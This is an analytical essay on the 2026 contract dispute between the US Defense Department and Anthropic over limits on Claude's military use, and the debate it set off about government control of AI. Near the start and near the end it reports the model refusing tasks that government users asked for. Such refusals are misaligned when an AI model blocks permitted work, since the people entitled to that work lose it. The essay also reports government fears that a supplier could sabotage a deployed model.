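# How governments' early use of powerful AI could set precedents, and how state control of it could entrench power

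## How the US government and Anthropic came into conflict over the use of AI

A few private companies, including OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments that want a frontier model for intelligence or military work mostly buy access from one of these companies on negotiated terms. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which develops the model Claude, failed to agree on terms. Within days, President Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk to national security.

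Contract disputes between the Pentagon and its suppliers are common, but this one drew attention far outside procurement law because many people expect much more powerful AI soon and think that today's rules, contract terms and expectations will carry over to it. Some of them fear that a government with such AI and no outside limits on its use could entrench itself for a very long time. How much we can learn about these concerns from one dispute depends on what the two sides disagreed about, which was considerably narrower than their public statements suggested.

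### How Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text until it can write, analyse documents and produce code. With access to tools, it can also carry out long tasks without anyone directing each step. Its uses are not fixed in advance. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, contrasted it in this respect with a gun or a jet engine. A buyer of jet engines knows roughly how it will use them in five years.

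Secret work adds a practical obstacle, because many classified systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the public internet. Officials cannot simply log in to a company's website, so someone has to install a copy of the model on computers inside the system. Amazon had such computers in a cloud it had built for secret and top secret material under a 2013 partnership with the US intelligence agencies. It invested billions of dollars in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024. In 2024, Palantir, a data-analysis contractor that already supplied military and spy agencies, joined the two companies to offer Claude on Palantir's systems. Anthropic dates its support for the military to June 2024, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) dates defense and intelligence agencies' use of Claude through Palantir to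 November of that year.

The relationship then grew quickly. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that can do tasks such as analysing Top Secret documents. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August Anthropic agreed to supply civilian agencies for $1 each.

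The fullest record of what Anthropic can do after the Pentagon installs its model is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side disputed. Once Anthropic hands over the model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. The installed copy does not change by itself. Updating it means training a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before anyone may use it in operations.

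### Usage restrictions and "any lawful use"

A usage restriction, which the press often calls a "red line", is a supplier's term forbidding certain uses of its model. It differs from a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, because the agency was running the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to get the model to answer them, which no contract change could have done. Lin described the restrictions on the Pentagon's use, by contrast, as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

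An "any lawful use" term (also reported as "all lawful purposes") lets the government use the model for anything the law allows, so the supplier can't add restrictions of its own. It differs from a contract with supplier restrictions only for uses that are legal but that the supplier would refuse. Anthropic thought there were such uses, and that surveillance law in particular had fallen behind what AI makes possible.

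The Pentagon at first tolerated Anthropic's restrictions. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had considered the restrictions a security problem at the time.

### The two uses Anthropic refused, and the ones it accepted

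By February 2026 Anthropic had given up most of its restrictions but still held to two, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive set these out on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

Mass domestic surveillance means collecting or analysing data about a country's own residents at scale, without individual suspicion. Amodei did not define the term but gave an example. He said the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine these scattered records into a full picture of any person's life. He called this use incompatible with democratic values and did not suggest that a better model would change his mind.

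Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that take humans "out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. The court papers mostly call this "lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic's refusal to allow this use was conditional. Amodei wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, that current models were not reliable enough to run them, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

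Anthropic accepted a wide range of national security uses. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon in January 2026 permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. Amodei also mentioned operational planning, modeling and simulation, and he called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital to the defense of democracy. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Inquirer that the company had also agreed to missile defense. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) that it supported all lawful national security uses of AI apart from the two exceptions, which to its knowledge had not affected a single mission.

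The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons, and wanted only to use AI for all lawful purposes. Axios's *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* had reported a more practical objection from a senior administration official, who said that the edges of the two categories were blurry and that the military could not negotiate individual cases with a supplier or risk having Claude block something unexpectedly. The text of the contract was not public, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* noted at the time, so outsiders could not easily judge how blurry the edges were.

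By both sides' accounts, nobody was proposing to do either thing, and the dispute was about whether a supplier could put the prohibition in a contract. Some observers doubted the Pentagon's account. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, inferred from the refusal that the department wanted much more automation in surveillance and weapons, though it conceded that outsiders did not know what the Pentagon had done or meant to do with Claude.

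### From a negotiation to an ultimatum

According to the court record, the dispute began in the fall of 2025, earlier than in many accounts, including Astral Codex Ten's, in which the Pentagon reopened the contract in January 2026. That fall, the two sides were discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and officials told Anthropic that it would have to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". From 4 December, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. The demand became general policy on 9 January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract through which it buys AI services.

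The other suppliers faced the same demand and gave way sooner. According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift their ordinary user guardrails for unclassified Pentagon work, and officials told the Inquirer that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. Anthropic still had some leverage because its model was the one already embedded in classified work. The official who complained to Axios about Anthropic admitted that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly, since the other companies were "just behind" on specialized government applications.

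Two episodes soured the talks, and the parties contradict each other about both. In one, according to a defense official who spoke to the Inquirer, Michael asked Amodei at a meeting in January whether the military could, hypothetically, use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States. The official said Amodei answered, in effect, that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this account "patently false". Michael later made what appears to be a version of the same complaint in court, but he dated it to 4 December 2025 and said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would need to call in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. His version is less dramatic but a more plausible grievance, because an exception that depends on a phone call is of little use in an emergency.

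The other episode concerned a real operation, the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Axios reported that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir. According to the senior official, an Anthropic executive then asked someone at Palantir whether Claude had been used, in a way that implied disapproval because there had been shooting and people were hit. Anthropic denied this, and its spokesperson told Axios that the company had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon, or with industry partners beyond routine technical matters. The government's court filings contain a similar account that doesn't name the executive, the software vendor or the operation. Even in the government's version, the executive only asked a question, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use at issue. Neither side disputes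 that Amodei told the Pentagon, before any sanctions, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

The Internet Governance Project reports that Anthropic also asked for explicit language against the bulk collection of Americans' publicly available information, and the Pentagon refused. Anthropic complained that the compromise wording it received included legal phrasing that would let officials set the safeguards aside whenever they chose.

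On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in person. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said he had other vendors who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February (5:01 in press reports) to accept all lawful uses.

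### The supply-chain designation and the Defense Production Act

Hegseth attached two threats to the deadline, beyond the loss of the contract, and they rest on very different laws.

The first was a supply-chain risk designation, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security. It excludes the supplier's products from covered government work. The power comes from a statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, that grew out of concern in Congress around 2010 that the globalization of the computer industry had left military systems open to attack. Congress defined the risk as one that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the Pentagon, in its 2012 instructions, referred to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Before using the power, the secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and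 that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Anthropic pointed out that no one had publicly applied the label to an American company before.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the president could make manufacturers put military orders ahead of civilian ones and could direct scarce materials to defense. Hegseth warned that the Pentagon might use the Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. It is unclear whether a law about priority for orders can force a company to change its software licensing terms, and the Inquirer found that experts disagreed.

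Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. A product can be both, and a military that depends heavily on one supplier has reason to worry about that supplier, but the two remedies conflict. A designation removes software from sensitive systems because its maker might sabotage it. An order under the 1950 act would have brought Claude further into those systems, with fewer conditions and from a maker that now had a grudge. It is hard to see why an official who seriously feared sabotage would consider such an order, and Lin later made a similar argument.

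### The deadline and the week after it

Amodei published his refusal on the evening of 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military personally.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with it. Anthropic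 answered that he had no authority to ban those dealings, and the government's lawyer later conceded in court that the ban had no legal effect. Agencies acted at once. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended it on its shared AI platform.

The same night, the Pentagon and OpenAI announced their own agreement, whose terms have been disputed since. Amodei attacked it as "safety theater" in a message to his staff. The message leaked on 4 March, and a day later he apologized for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026).

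The phase-out period allowed Claude to stay in service temporarily. The Internet Governance Project reports that the military used it in the attack on Iran on 28 February, less than a day after the president's order.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received two letters about it the next day. One cited § 3252 and the other cited a separate procurement law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, so the dispute ended up in two courts at once. Amodei read the designation as much narrower than Hegseth's post. In his reading, it covered the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left contractors free to use it for other work. Michael was still negotiating on the morning the letters arrived, when he emailed Amodei that after seeing the latest draft, "I think we are very close here."

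Michael set out the stated grounds for the designation in a memorandum of 2 March. He wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it sought an approval role in operations, became hostile in the press and questioned the use of its technology during active operations. In an April order, three appeals judges in Washington gave a plainer account, writing that the impetus was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduced the order in *Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation of Claude* (2026). Anthropic sued on 9 March, in California over the first letter and in Washington over the second.

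As of December 2026, the Pentagon no longer uses Claude and the courts remain divided. Lin ruled the government's measures unlawful in August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and that request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

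## The case for suppliers refusing some government uses

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it refused to allow two uses that the Pentagon said it didn't want. Its defenders think the refusal was worth the lost business because they expect governments to later have models that can do most of the work of analysts, police and soldiers. They think whatever people get used to in the next few years will carry over to those models.

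The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument at length in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, an essay he published in March 2026, soon after the designation. He calls the dispute a "warning shot" and expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce in the military, the government and private companies within 20 years. He thinks language models are probably not doing anything mission-critical yet, so the country has a chance to think about whom that workforce should obey before much depends on the answer.

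There may be less time than he assumed. Amodei had already called Claude's work for the Pentagon "mission-critical" in his February statement, and the military was using Claude in a war by the time the essay appeared.

### From a shortage of staff to a shared expectation

Patel first argues that AI removes a practical limit on surveillance. Under current law, he writes, the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans against unreasonable searches, does not cover data they have shared with a bank, phone carrier or email provider. The government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. People still kept some privacy because no agency had the staff to watch every camera feed, cross-reference every transaction or read every message. AI can do that work, and he estimates that using it to watch every camera in America would cost about $30 billion a year, a figure that is falling fast. Congress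 has passed no law to protect that privacy once agencies no longer need the staff.

Amodei wrote that mass domestic surveillance, to the extent that it is legal, is legal only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. He noted that intelligence agencies have acknowledged privacy concerns about buying Americans' records, and that members of both parties in Congress have opposed the practice. Two days later, he argued in a television interview that Congress needed to set formal guardrails (transcribed in The Singju Post, 2026). In his view, then, a supplier's refusal is a temporary safeguard until legislators act.

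The Pentagon answered that the law already forbids mass surveillance. Patel thinks relying on this would be naive, and he cites the phone-records program that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. The 2001 Patriot Act let the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The agency took this as permission to collect practically every phone record in the country, arguing that some might prove useful someday, and a secret court approved the collection for years. Under an "any lawful use" term, the officials who want to use a model are also the first to decide what the law allows.

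Patel concludes that if staff are no longer scarce and officials can read the law generously, the only remaining barrier is the political expectation that "this is not something we do here". He praises Anthropic for helping to set that expectation. The precedent he has in mind is a shared sense of what is unacceptable, like the one that formed around the use of nuclear weapons after 1945, rather than a court ruling or a standard contract term.

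"Only" is too strong, because officials who wanted to run such a program would still need money from Congress and people willing to build it, and they might have to defend it in court. Patel also ends by asking for new laws, which would be pointless if nothing but custom ever restrained governments. But his argument works with a weaker premise, that when surveillance becomes cheap and the law is loose, what officials and voters consider unacceptable matters more than before. This is hard to dispute, although it leaves open whether a company's refusal has any effect on their views.

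Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, has long argued for more government oversight of AI. He suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome contractual limits on AI even if he trusted himself completely, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor (Wiblin 2026). But the Pentagon accepted both restrictions in this contract in July 2025 and was demanding their removal by that fall, so they are unlikely to restrain the next administration.

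### Declining to buy and punishing a refusal

Patel does not think the government had to accept Anthropic's terms, and writes that as defense secretary he would probably have turned the deal down. He imagines a future Democratic administration negotiating with Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service, while Musk reserves the right to cut it off if he decides that a war lacks authorization from Congress. Patel argues that a military can't give a private company a kill switch for something its operations depend on, even if the condition sounds reasonable. Amodei also conceded that it was the department's "prerogative" to pick contractors that suited it.

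Dean Ball is more critical of Anthropic's terms. He worked in the Trump White House and, according to the Hoover Institution, was the main staff author of its AI Action Plan. In *Clawed*, an essay published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional on 2 March, he notes that defense contracts are full of restrictions. For instance, a manufacturer may certify a jet only up to a certain altitude and treat any flight above it as a breach of warranty. To him, Anthropic's terms felt more like telling the air force that it may not fly above that altitude, which is a policy decision. He thinks the military probably should not agree to such terms and companies should not ask for them. He says the proper way to set policy is to pass a law, but adds that Congress has become so unlikely to pass one that people who want a result soon turn to other means.

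Ball thinks the Pentagon's rational response would have been to cancel the contract and say publicly why. It could also have written a procurement rule against policy restrictions in classified AI work. The rule could have covered subcontractors, which mattered because the Pentagon worried that another company's product containing Claude would be subject to Anthropic's terms. If Anthropic had kept its restrictions, it would have lost its classified defense work under a rule that applied to everyone.

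Ball objects to what the Pentagon did instead. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings would have stopped Nvidia from selling chips to Anthropic and forced Amazon and Google to give up their investments in it. Ball called this an intention to commit "corporate murder", though he doubted that Hegseth had the power to carry it out. He thinks it would be no different in principle if the military offered to buy individual search data from Google and threatened to designate the company if it objected. He argues that private property no longer means much if a company cannot refuse a sale without the government treating it as an enemy.

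Patel agrees, and expects the threat to grow as AI spreads. A contractor can keep Claude out of its Pentagon work today, but may not be able to once Claude writes the code behind the cloud services that the Pentagon rents. He also lists other ways the government could hurt a company that resists, such as withholding permits for the power plants that data centers need, or pressing its chip suppliers through their own federal contracts. Nathan Lambert (2026) reported in *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* that in June 2026 the executive branch forced Anthropic to turn off its newest models, even for its own staff. Whatever the reason for that order, it showed how much power the government already had over a leading supplier.

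The complaint about punishment is the most secure part of the case because it doesn't depend on the rest. It would stand even if Anthropic's restrictions were unwise, as Ball half believes, or if no refusal ever changed anyone's expectations. The punishment also sets its own precedent, since other companies can see what happened to Anthropic when it refused. When the formal designation arrived, Ball warned against describing it as the government "backing down" from Hegseth's broader threat, because that description could encourage the government to go further. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, quotes the warning and agrees with it.

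### The charge of hypocrisy

Many of Anthropic's defenders had spent years asking the state to take more control of AI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote on Twitter that every one of them was now against it. Wiblin, who counts himself among the accused, answers that the charge reduces many separate questions to whether the government should have more control or less. Someone can support a law that lets a city's fire chief close streets for public safety and still object when the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes from drivers. Similarly, wanting public oversight of how companies train frontier models does not commit anyone to letting the Pentagon force a company to drop its ban on domestic surveillance.

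Wiblin admits that a good procedure can produce a bad result. A person might think that cities should decide on zoning and also that the current mayor is doing harm by blocking all new housing. Wiblin says that weighing the procedure against its results is just clear thinking, and that nobody has to consider only the procedure.

This answers the charge of inconsistency but leaves a more practical worry unanswered. In his own example, the city gave the chief the power he abused. Patel, who shares Wiblin's view of the Pentagon's conduct, fears that officials would misuse regulatory powers over AI in much the same way, and calls Anthropic naive for asking for them. People who want oversight of AI companies can oppose Hegseth without hypocrisy, but they need to explain how they would keep someone like him from misusing that oversight.

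### Whether open models make refusal futile

Patel concedes that open models will make any supplier's restrictions ineffective before long. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model, and the developer has no practical way to take it back. If the best models of early 2027 could run mass surveillance with their safeguards removed, Patel expects that open models will be able to do the same by 2028 at the latest. Even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI kept their restrictions, the government could then use an open model that is good enough to take notes on a camera feed.

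His timing may be wrong. Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute AI2, discussed the dispute with Ball in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* in March. Both expected the gap between open models and the best closed ones to widen, and Ball thought the American companies would extend their lead over the next five years. Lambert added that weights are little use without the software and hardware around them. A very large open model might need chips that cost $100,000 a day to run.

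Neither point helps Anthropic much. The cost is about $37 million a year, which the Pentagon can easily afford. And surveillance doesn't need the best model. An open model that can describe a video feed and match names across databases stays useful for surveillance however much frontier models improve. Open models' lag behind the frontier matters more for weapons, where Amodei objected that even frontier models were too unreliable.

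The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. In July, Lambert (2026) warned in *6 months to live for open models* that government action could leave them permanently at a disadvantage. But a government that restricted public access to open models could presumably still use them itself.

The Pentagon did not have to wait for open models to catch up. On 1 May it signed agreements with seven companies to run their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", DW reported. The seven included OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that makes open models, but not Anthropic. TechSpot took the inclusion of Reflection and Nvidia as a sign that the Pentagon was moving toward open-source AI. In Fortune (2026), the retired general James Marks gave the military reason for using several suppliers, which is that no commander would accept a weapon system or communications network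 with a single point of failure.

So one company's refusal does little to keep the capability out of the government's hands, and Patel agrees that "individual acts of corporate courage" will not solve the problem. Ball sees open models as partial protection, an "insurance policy" for citizens, who could keep using them because the government would have no company to pressure. Patel doubts that open models would offset the government's advantage. He argues that AI gives everyone more leverage on whatever power they already have, and the government starts with a monopoly on violence.

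### What the restrictions allowed at Minab

Some critics think the restrictions forbid too little to matter. Amodei himself has stressed how narrow they are, telling CBS that Anthropic accepted 98% to 99% of the military's uses, according to Fortune (2026). On 5 March he wrote that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and gave the company no part in operational decisions. The surveillance restriction does not cover foreigners abroad, because Anthropic supports lawful foreign intelligence work. A strike on the first day of the war with Iran showed how much the weapons restriction does not cover.

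On 28 February a US airstrike hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). US Central Command, which ran the campaign, was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets and match weapons to them. The command struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

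In June, Bloomberg asked Amodei about the school. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what part Claude had played, because Anthropic could not see how the military used it. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, and that he thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objected that he could not know whether the use had complied without knowing what part Claude had played. The objection seems right, because a supplier that can't see how a buyer uses its model has to take the buyer's word that it is following the restrictions.

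Press reports mostly support Amodei's guess about the human decision, though they are less reassuring about how much that decision involved. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited people who blamed human reviewers working from outdated information. US forces have made similar errors before. Crootof (2026) cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike, also in Afghanistan, that killed ten civilians.

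According to a fuller account by Bloomberg, which EconoTimes summarized in October, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven recommended it for attack. Bloomberg's sources said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that work on target lists that had once taken hours took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site. The two accounts are compatible, since human error could have left the record out of date, and the record could then have passed through Maven into a list that people approved quickly. Lawmakers demanded the Pentagon's own findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

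If Bloomberg's account is right, nobody breached Anthropic's restriction, because it covers weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and here people were in the loop. But Amodei had written that such weapons could not match the "critical judgment" of trained troops, and a person who quickly approves machine-made lists may not be exercising much of it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, has warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval is little more than a "rubber stamp", as The Next Web reported. To deal with this, a restriction would have to set how long reviewers must take or what they must check. That would come much closer to the interference in operations that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of wanting.

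Minab therefore weakens the claim that Anthropic's terms kept AI-assisted killing under careful human control. It also makes the Pentagon's fear of a corporate veto seem exaggerated, since Amodei claimed no right to object even to this use. Patel's argument is mostly unaffected because it is about surveillance.

### Whether the refusal has changed expectations

No one has yet shown that a public refusal makes people less willing to accept mass surveillance. Wiblin does cite a poll by YouGov and The Economist in which almost twice as many Americans backed limits set by AI companies on military use as thought the military should be free to use the tools as it liked, but a single poll can't show whether the dispute produced that opinion or people already held it. Wiblin also notes that OpenAI and Microsoft backed the legal challenge to the designation. Both companies then signed the Pentagon's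 May agreements, so they seem to have been defending a supplier's right to refuse without wanting to use it in the same way.

Ball applauds the AI companies for caring about the two restrictions, though he would not have put them in a contract. He calls the dispute the first major public debate about who should control frontier AI. Starting that debate is an achievement, but a smaller one than Patel credits Anthropic with.

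Other suppliers' behavior suggests that refusing some government uses may not become a custom among companies. Such a custom can form only if outsiders can see who is keeping to it. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about safeguards against misuse in its contracts, by then with eight companies. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, doubts that companies would keep to such a custom. He told The National (2026) in March that AI companies keep breaking their own voluntary red lines, and pointed out that Anthropic had recently revised some of its internal guidelines. Anthropic had also given up most of its original restrictions on the Pentagon before it refused to drop the last two.

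The dispute led the Pentagon to say publicly that it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance. If a later official started such a program, journalists and members of Congress could quote that statement back to the department. Patel expects little from such denials, because no government will describe its own program as mass surveillance. Amodei's term is undefined, so it would not settle the argument either.

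## The case for leaving the decision to elected government

Patel's forecast that AIs will do nearly all the military's work can also be used to argue against Anthropic. If so much of a state's power depends on products from a few companies, those companies could gain a say in how the state uses that power. Some people who side with the Pentagon think this would be undemocratic, others think it would make the armed forces unreliable, and the most pragmatic think no government will tolerate it.

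### Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive

Palmer Luckey founded the defense company Anduril, whose products include an autonomous fighter jet. In a post on X quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, he asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Americans can vote out a president who uses weapons badly, but they have no vote on who runs Anthropic. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell similarly wrote during the negotiations with Anthropic that the Pentagon would "not let ANY company dictate the terms" of operational decisions, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026).

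Luckey also thinks the disputed terms are too unclear for a supplier to police. When people tell him that an exception for defensive weapons would solve the problem, he asks what "defensive" means. A weapon might protect a ship during an attack that the United States started, or a carrier group might sit off the coast of a country that regards its presence as aggression. "Autonomous" is no easier to define. Even a ban on targeting innocent civilians, another of his examples, requires someone to decide who is a civilian and what counts as targeting, and putting the ban in a contract gives the supplier a say in those decisions.

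The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers. In Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), Luckey predicted a "patchwork" in which planners would have to check every operation and tool against five companies' limits. Those limits might also look arbitrary. Small Wars Journal pointed out that Anthropic's models supported a campaign against Iran that struck more than 1,700 targets in 72 hours, while the company still refused autonomous targeting and domestic spying. It called this "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". That is a little unfair, since someone can support a war and still object to an unreliable weapon. But the limits did reflect one company's judgment, and another company could have set different ones.

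Unclear terms are a problem for both Anthropic, which never publicly defined mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon. Someone has to interpret "autonomous" under any rule, including the military's own policies and acts of Congress. The security agencies' reading of "relevant" in the Patriot Act shows how far officials can stretch a word. Vagueness is a much better reason to have a court or another outsider decide what a limit means than to leave the decision to the officials the limit is supposed to restrain.

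Luckey has also undercut his own claim that the restrictions were intolerable. In his post he described agreeing to them as a position that the United States "cannot possibly accept". Later in March he told Axios that somebody "probably could have gotten something equivalent to those policies" by raising the matter more tactfully. If a more tactful company could have had the same limits, they must be compatible with democracy.

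The main reply to Luckey is that elected leaders can order violations of people's rights. Dwarkesh Patel rejects the idea that winning an election entitles a leader to a company's help in spying on citizens or punishing them for their politics. Wiblin (2026) accuses Luckey of using "believe in democracy" in two senses. One is that elected officials should run the military, which few people dispute. The other is that everyone must do the work officials ask of them, which Wiblin associates with China and North Korea.

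Luckey comes close to the second meaning. In an interview covered in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong* (Angelo, 2026), he said that a defense company that sets limits beyond those in law on whom it will work with is asking for a "corporatocracy". He was referring to Google, which left Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analysing drone footage with AI, after thousands of its employees protested in 2018. If such refusals had prevailed, he said, Silicon Valley executives would have had more power over foreign policy than the president. But Google only stopped doing the work itself. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors and used Palantir's version to choose targets in Iran this year.

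Elections are also a weak check on secret programs. Voters can punish only what they find out about, and the Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks under an unpublished contract. The demand for models "free from usage policy constraints", quoted in *When the court said Orwellian*, came from Hegseth's January memorandum rather than an act of Congress. The title of The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* defends the company on similar grounds. But it also partly supports Luckey's position, because if the job belongs to Congress, Anthropic is at best a stand-in.

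The democratic argument gives elected officials a good claim to decide how the military uses the AI it has bought. It does not justify forcing a company to sell, and it is weaker where the public can't see what the officials are doing.

### A tool that its maker can switch off

Although Patel sides with Anthropic, he makes the government's best case when he imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off Starlink if a Democratic administration fights a war that Congress has not authorized. The example works partly because many people who were glad to see Amodei stand up to Hegseth would be alarmed to see Musk do the same to a president they had voted for. Musk's condition sounds reasonable because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents and legislators have long disagreed about which military actions need a vote. Musk would therefore be deciding a constitutional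 question himself, possibly while troops in the field were relying on his satellites. Even if he never cut the service off, a president who knew that he could would have to consider his opinion before each operation.

Government lawyers described Claude in similar terms. In a filing quoted by AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), they wrote that the Pentagon "is not required to tolerate the risk" of losing critical systems at pivotal moments. They feared that Anthropic might turn off access to Claude or push a harmful update if the company disapproved of an operation.

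The most alarming part of the Starlink example, losing the tool in the middle of a battle, does not apply to Claude. Musk's company SpaceX operates the satellites and could refuse service at any hour, but Anthropic could not shut down or update the Pentagon's installed copy of Claude on its own. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Wiblin adds that the contract ruled out a sudden cut-off, and that the government accepted the same termination terms from OpenAI soon afterwards.

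Anthropic could still have withdrawn gradually, by declining to renew the contract or by keeping its newer models back and leaving the military with an increasingly outdated copy. Fortune's *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official* (2026) cited a report that removing Claude from defense work could take months. In May the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). New restrictions are a more realistic fear than sabotage. A supplier that added one at every renewal would gain influence as the military came to depend on it.

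Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that a department that does not trust a supplier can stop buying from it. Distrust would still be a problem during the months of transition, though the Pentagon's May agreements with other suppliers could shorten that period.

The majority that upheld the designation in September worried instead about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, Reuters reported. The opinion noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A model that refuses an order in an emergency is dangerous, but the refusal comes from its training, and deleting the contract terms that Hegseth objected to would not have changed it. Any other company's model might also refuse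 unexpectedly.

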